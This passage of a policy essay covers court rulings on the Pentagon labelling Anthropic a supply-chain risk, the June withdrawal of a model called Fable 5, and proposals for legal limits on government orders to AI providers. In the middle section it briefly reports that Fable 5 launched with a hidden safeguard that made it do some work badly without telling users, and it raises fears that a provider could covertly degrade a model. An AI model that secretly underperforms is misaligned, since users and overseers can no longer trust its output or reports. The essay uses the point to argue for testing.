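| Law the Pentagon relied on | Defence procurement law first passed in 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the measures for the time being | 8 April: left the designation in force |
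| Main ruling | 27 August: designation and wider bans unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| View of the risk | No basis for expecting sabotage | Fear of manipulation was reasonable |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that it had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. Lin thought this described covert attacks, not a supplier that argues openly about a contract.

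The Pentagon first warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. It dropped that claim in court and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. A day after the formal designation, the official who had written the risk assessment emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin observed that this is hard to reconcile with the official's view that Anthropic was a hostile company.

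The appeals court in Washington was more willing to defer to the Pentagon. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing authorised work. Katsas was worried about changes before delivery, so Lin's finding that Anthropic can't change a delivered model doesn't address his concern. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each version before using it and decides when to install a new one.

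Such tests might miss a subtle change, and Anthropic's own conduct gives some reason to worry. Fable 5 is not the military's version of Claude, but it launched with a hidden safeguard, which shows that a provider can build a model to do some work badly without telling the user. Any provider could do the same, so this is a better argument for testing all military AI than for excluding one company.

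Frazier criticises the appeals court in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The Computer and Communications Industry Association also objects to the ruling, warning in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a risk.

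Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November. Morse expects the court to grant it because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

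For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in defence work. Lin's ruling blocked the much broader attempt to cut Anthropic off from other agencies and from contractors' unrelated business, though Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

### What each side can take from these events

Supporters of hosted models can point to the speed of the June withdrawal. If Fable 5 had been able to help a novice cause a disaster, Anthropic could have blocked all new requests within an evening, which Moonshot could not do with Kimi K3. The episode is good evidence that this power exists, but it does little to show that using it prevented harm, given what other models could already do.

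Supporters of open access can cite the same evening as evidence, because a single government letter cut off lawful users in every country, including Americans, whom the order did not mention. This is the single point of failure that the July letter on open weights warned about. A company running a downloaded model would have kept its access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. Such checks would let a provider obey a similar order without cutting off everyone, but users would have to prove their citizenship to the provider.

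The Pentagon dispute is more awkward for both the case for an accountable provider and the case for open weights. The first assumes that outside pressure makes a company prevent more harm. In this dispute, a government pressed for fewer restrictions and threatened the company with a loss far larger than the fines in California's AI law. Other providers may conclude that it is safer never to refuse the state. But open weights would not have protected anyone from surveillance either. If Claude's weights had been public, the Pentagon could have downloaded the model and used it as it liked, without negotiating.

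These events give the most support to people who want public rules, because in both cases officials acted first and gave their reasons later. Existing law did not prevent this. The procurement law that Lin applied requires the defence secretary to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. Lin found no sign that Hegseth had done either.

### Who should be able to overrule a provider

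Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe model. Its complaint in June was that this should happen through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It is less clear what such a process should look like when officials believe they have only hours to act.

A government can reasonably order a provider to withdraw a model before a full hearing, because the provider can restore access if the order was a mistake. The government should then have to justify the order quickly. It could give the provider its evidence within a day, and independent testers could check whether other available models have the same ability. The order could lapse after a week unless a court renewed it. Under that limit, officials would have had to show by 19 June that Fable 5 added to what hackers could already do, or let it return 12 days earlier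 than they did.

Officials should also have to try the narrowest measure that would work. Fable 5 already passed suspicious requests to a weaker model. The government could have asked Anthropic to send every request about computer security to that model for a few days, which would have annoyed programmers but left Fable 5 available to almost everyone else. The eventual solution included a better filter anyway.

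Orders to permit a use need stricter limits, because surveillance and killing are much harder to undo than a suspended account. Hegseth had a point that elected governments, not technology executives, should decide how an army fights. But Congress is also part of the elected government, and it could decide which kinds of AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to allow. Courts could enforce those limits on every supplier, so that neither the Pentagon nor the public would have to rely on one company to set them.

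Anthropic could still decline to sell, and the Pentagon could still choose another supplier, as Lin stressed. Before compelling a company to supply a model for uses it considers dangerous, the government should at least have to convince a court that the need is real and that no other supplier can meet it. The government should not be allowed to punish a refusal by trying to destroy the company's unrelated business, since that would make every other provider's safeguards depend on what officials want.

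None of this would help users abroad. A British hospital or an Indian software firm that lost Fable 5 in June had no vote in the United States, and its own government could not overrule the order. An American statute might give Anthropic a hearing, but foreign customers would still have no say in the decision. They could reduce their dependence on such decisions by keeping a downloaded model in reserve, even a less capable one.
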